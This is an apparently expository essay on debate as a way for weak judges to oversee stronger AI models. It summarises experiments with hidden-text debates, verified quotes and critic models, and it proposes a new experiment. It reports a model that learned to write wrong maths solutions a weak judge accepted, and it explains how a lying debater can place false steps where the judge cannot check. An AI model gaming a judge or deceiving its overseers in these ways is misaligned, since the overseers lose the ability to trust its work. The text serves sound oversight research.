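The judge's background knowledge still matters, because the argument works only if both logs are possible given what she knows. If she knows that the reactor's safety valve makes 84 °C impossible, Alice's lie fails. The handbook can also contain base rates. If only one reactor in fifty overheats in a given week, a judge who always answers "no" is right 98% of the time, though she misses every reactor that overheats.

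A short piece of background knowledge can sometimes let the judge check every log. Suppose the plant's recorder signs each log digitally, and the handbook contains the 256-bit key for verifying its signatures. A debater who can't forge a signature can't pass off a false log as a signed one. The swap argument still holds against debaters with unlimited computing power, because they could forge the signatures.

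### What one look-up changes

Suppose the judge can read only one entry of y, at a position Bob chooses. If y has polynomial length, debate can still decide every problem it could decide if she could read all of y.

Alice first writes what she claims is a complete copy of y. Bob can challenge one entry, and the judge then compares it with the real record. Bob wins if the entry is false, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob makes no challenge, the two hold an ordinary debate about f(x, copy), which the judge can follow because the judge has the copy.

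If the correct answer is "yes", Alice writes a true copy, so any challenge fails and she can win the ordinary debate. If the correct answer is "no", either the copy contains an error that Bob can name, or it is true and Bob can win the ordinary debate.

A log with one reading per minute has 10,080 readings in a week, and the judge has to look at only one.

With a single expert, nobody tells the judge where to look, and spot checks fail as they did for the legal contract. If one reading in the week was above 80 °C, 100 random checks find it with a probability of about 1%. (A secret fingerprint of the log, as in Raz's protocol, would let her rely on one expert, but someone she trusts would have to read the log to compute it.)

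Whether one expert or two are arguing, a look-up is useful only if the judge can reach a record that they cannot alter.

### Experiments with a hidden passage

Several debate experiments have exactly this form. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), y was a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The question x came with a right and a wrong answer. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words altogether. The judge, a person or a language model, saw only the argument.

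The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotes, which work as look-ups.

| What the judge had | Model judge right | Human judge right |
|---|---|---|
| question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| one adviser, arguing for the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| two debaters | 76% | 88% |

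A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so most of what it had lacked was the text.

Khan and colleagues state the idea behind the swap argument in their list of limitations. Without verified quotes, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out. In their tests, accuracy was lower when debaters could only argue than when they could both argue and use verified quotes. It was highest when they could only quote, because arguments in the debaters' own words helped the liar.

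*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of hidden-text debate, says that this design makes the judge decide solely on the quality of the arguments. If that were literally true, the swap argument would apply, and a good enough liar could keep the judge from doing better than guessing. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments could do better because they had the quotes.

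Without the quotes, accuracy fell but did not have to fall to 50%, because real debaters are worse at lying than the ones in the proof. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. They made this less common by adjusting the prompts and using the most plausible wrong answer for each question.

A verified quote is also weaker than the look-up in the proof. It shows that certain words occur in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. If the quote is misleading, the opponent has to find another one that corrects it, and may fail. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually by choosing quotes badly.

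The errors with a single adviser were different. Most often, the judge failed to get the important quotes from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same about human judges in a 2023 experiment, where many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The judge has the same difficulty as someone searching 10,080 readings with no one to point out the bad one.

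*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) limited how much AI debaters could quote from the story. In one version of the rules, an argument could have up to 750 words, with fewer than 250 of them quoted. The experimenters chose questions that are hard to answer from a short quotation but easy for someone who understands the whole story. The judge therefore also has to work out what the quotes imply, so even an experiment that hides the passage from the judge tests some reasoning.

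Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the design with three sets of questions and four judge models. Every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering without the text. All four did best when they read the text themselves.

One of the three sets contains questions about Wikipedia articles, and Kenton and colleagues note that language models probably know much more about such articles than about obscure short stories. So the same fact can be case-specific for one judge and background knowledge for another who read the article years ago.

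### When the judge sees the whole question

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on questions with no hidden text, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models. On these questions y is empty, so a judge is at a disadvantage only if it is a weaker model. A weaker model has learned fewer facts and also reasons less well, and the design cannot separate these two effects.

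The benefits of debate were small. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than when it answered directly (p = 0.037). The difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without the debate.

Their analysis of errors shows how much the mixture varies from task to task. They read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles that state every premise, so the judge needed no other facts. In eleven of these, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other twelve were about general questions chosen to tempt models into common misconceptions. The judge had made a logical error in only one of these. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and in one case the judge could not have decided without outside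 information.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A model stronger than the judge, the proposer, gave an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct.

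They measured the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. F1 for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of approved answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that the judge approved. F1 for incorrect answers is calculated the same way, using the answers the judge rejected. If 65% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 65% of the time, but its macro-F1 is about 39%.

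| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
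| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% / 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right.

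Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at recognising correct answers than the judge is on its own, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and neither held for the other two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one holds. They warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

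Where debate helped, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. In 94–99% of cases, judges that saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges that also saw the rebuttals. In the theory, long debates can settle more than short ones, but the problems here were short enough for a judge to check a single objection.

The swap argument does not apply to these tasks, because the judge can test a claim against the problem in front of it. A judge that treats the critic's message as testimony loses this advantage and is in the same position as the chemist who hears about a log she cannot see.

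The puzzles test almost nothing but reasoning, since each includes all the examples needed to work out its rule. Programming also depends on knowledge of algorithms, and the judges probably had less of it than the debaters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. With training on the true answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

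Weakening the judge further made the model exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured longer texts.

Carro and colleagues' questions tested knowledge more than reasoning, but the debaters had no text hidden from the judges, and the judges could not look anything up. Among model judges with no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

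### Varying background knowledge alone

None of these experiments changes how much a judge knows about a subject while keeping its reasoning the same. Hiding a passage changes which case-specific facts the judge has, and using a weaker model changes both knowledge and reasoning.

Some experiments change how judges reason while keeping their knowledge fixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had the same judges reason step by step before answering, and accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. They suspect the judges' own reasoning led them to ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Khan and colleagues ran the same judge several times on each debate and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by 4 percentage points.

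Khan and colleagues also put up to four examples of correctly judged debates in the judge's prompt, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points and did not help GPT-3.5. These examples show the judge how to judge but don't teach it about the subject of the debate. Carro and colleagues came closest to varying how much a judge knows when they gave the same model a true or a false general belief, but this changed only whether its background information was correct.

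A cleaner experiment would use one judge model with a fixed limit on its reasoning and change only the handbook in its prompt. We would have to invent the subject, because otherwise the model's weights might already contain the handbook's facts. We could invent 50 substances, colour each blue or white, and let each pair react to form another of the 50, chosen at random. The full table of reactions would have 1,275 entries, including each substance's reaction with itself. Because the entries are random, no amount of reasoning could fill in a missing one.

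Each question names a starting substance and others to add in order, and asks whether the final product is blue. The number of additions sets how much reasoning the question needs, and the share of the table in the judge's prompt sets how much the judge knows. Irrelevant entries would replace the missing ones to keep the prompt the same length. The debaters would always have the whole table.

For questions with 32 additions, the theory predicts that debate will help a great deal if the judge has the whole table but too little time to work through 32 steps. Five rounds of halving reduce the dispute to one reaction, which the judge can look up in the table.

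If half the table is missing, almost every long question involves at least one reaction that the judge can't look up. A liar who can see which entries the judge has will place the false step there, and by the swap argument, the judge can then do no better than guess. So on these questions, half a table should be almost as bad as none. If the liar can't see which entries the judge has, a single false step has only an even chance of landing on a missing one. If the judge may look up one disputed entry in the full table, the missing half should no longer matter.

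The experiment would need about 290 questions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Running that many with model judges would cost little money. The experimenters could also train the table into the judge's weights instead of printing it in the prompt, which would be closer to how a chemist carries her knowledge. But training might also change how the model reasons, in which case the experiment would again vary two things at once.
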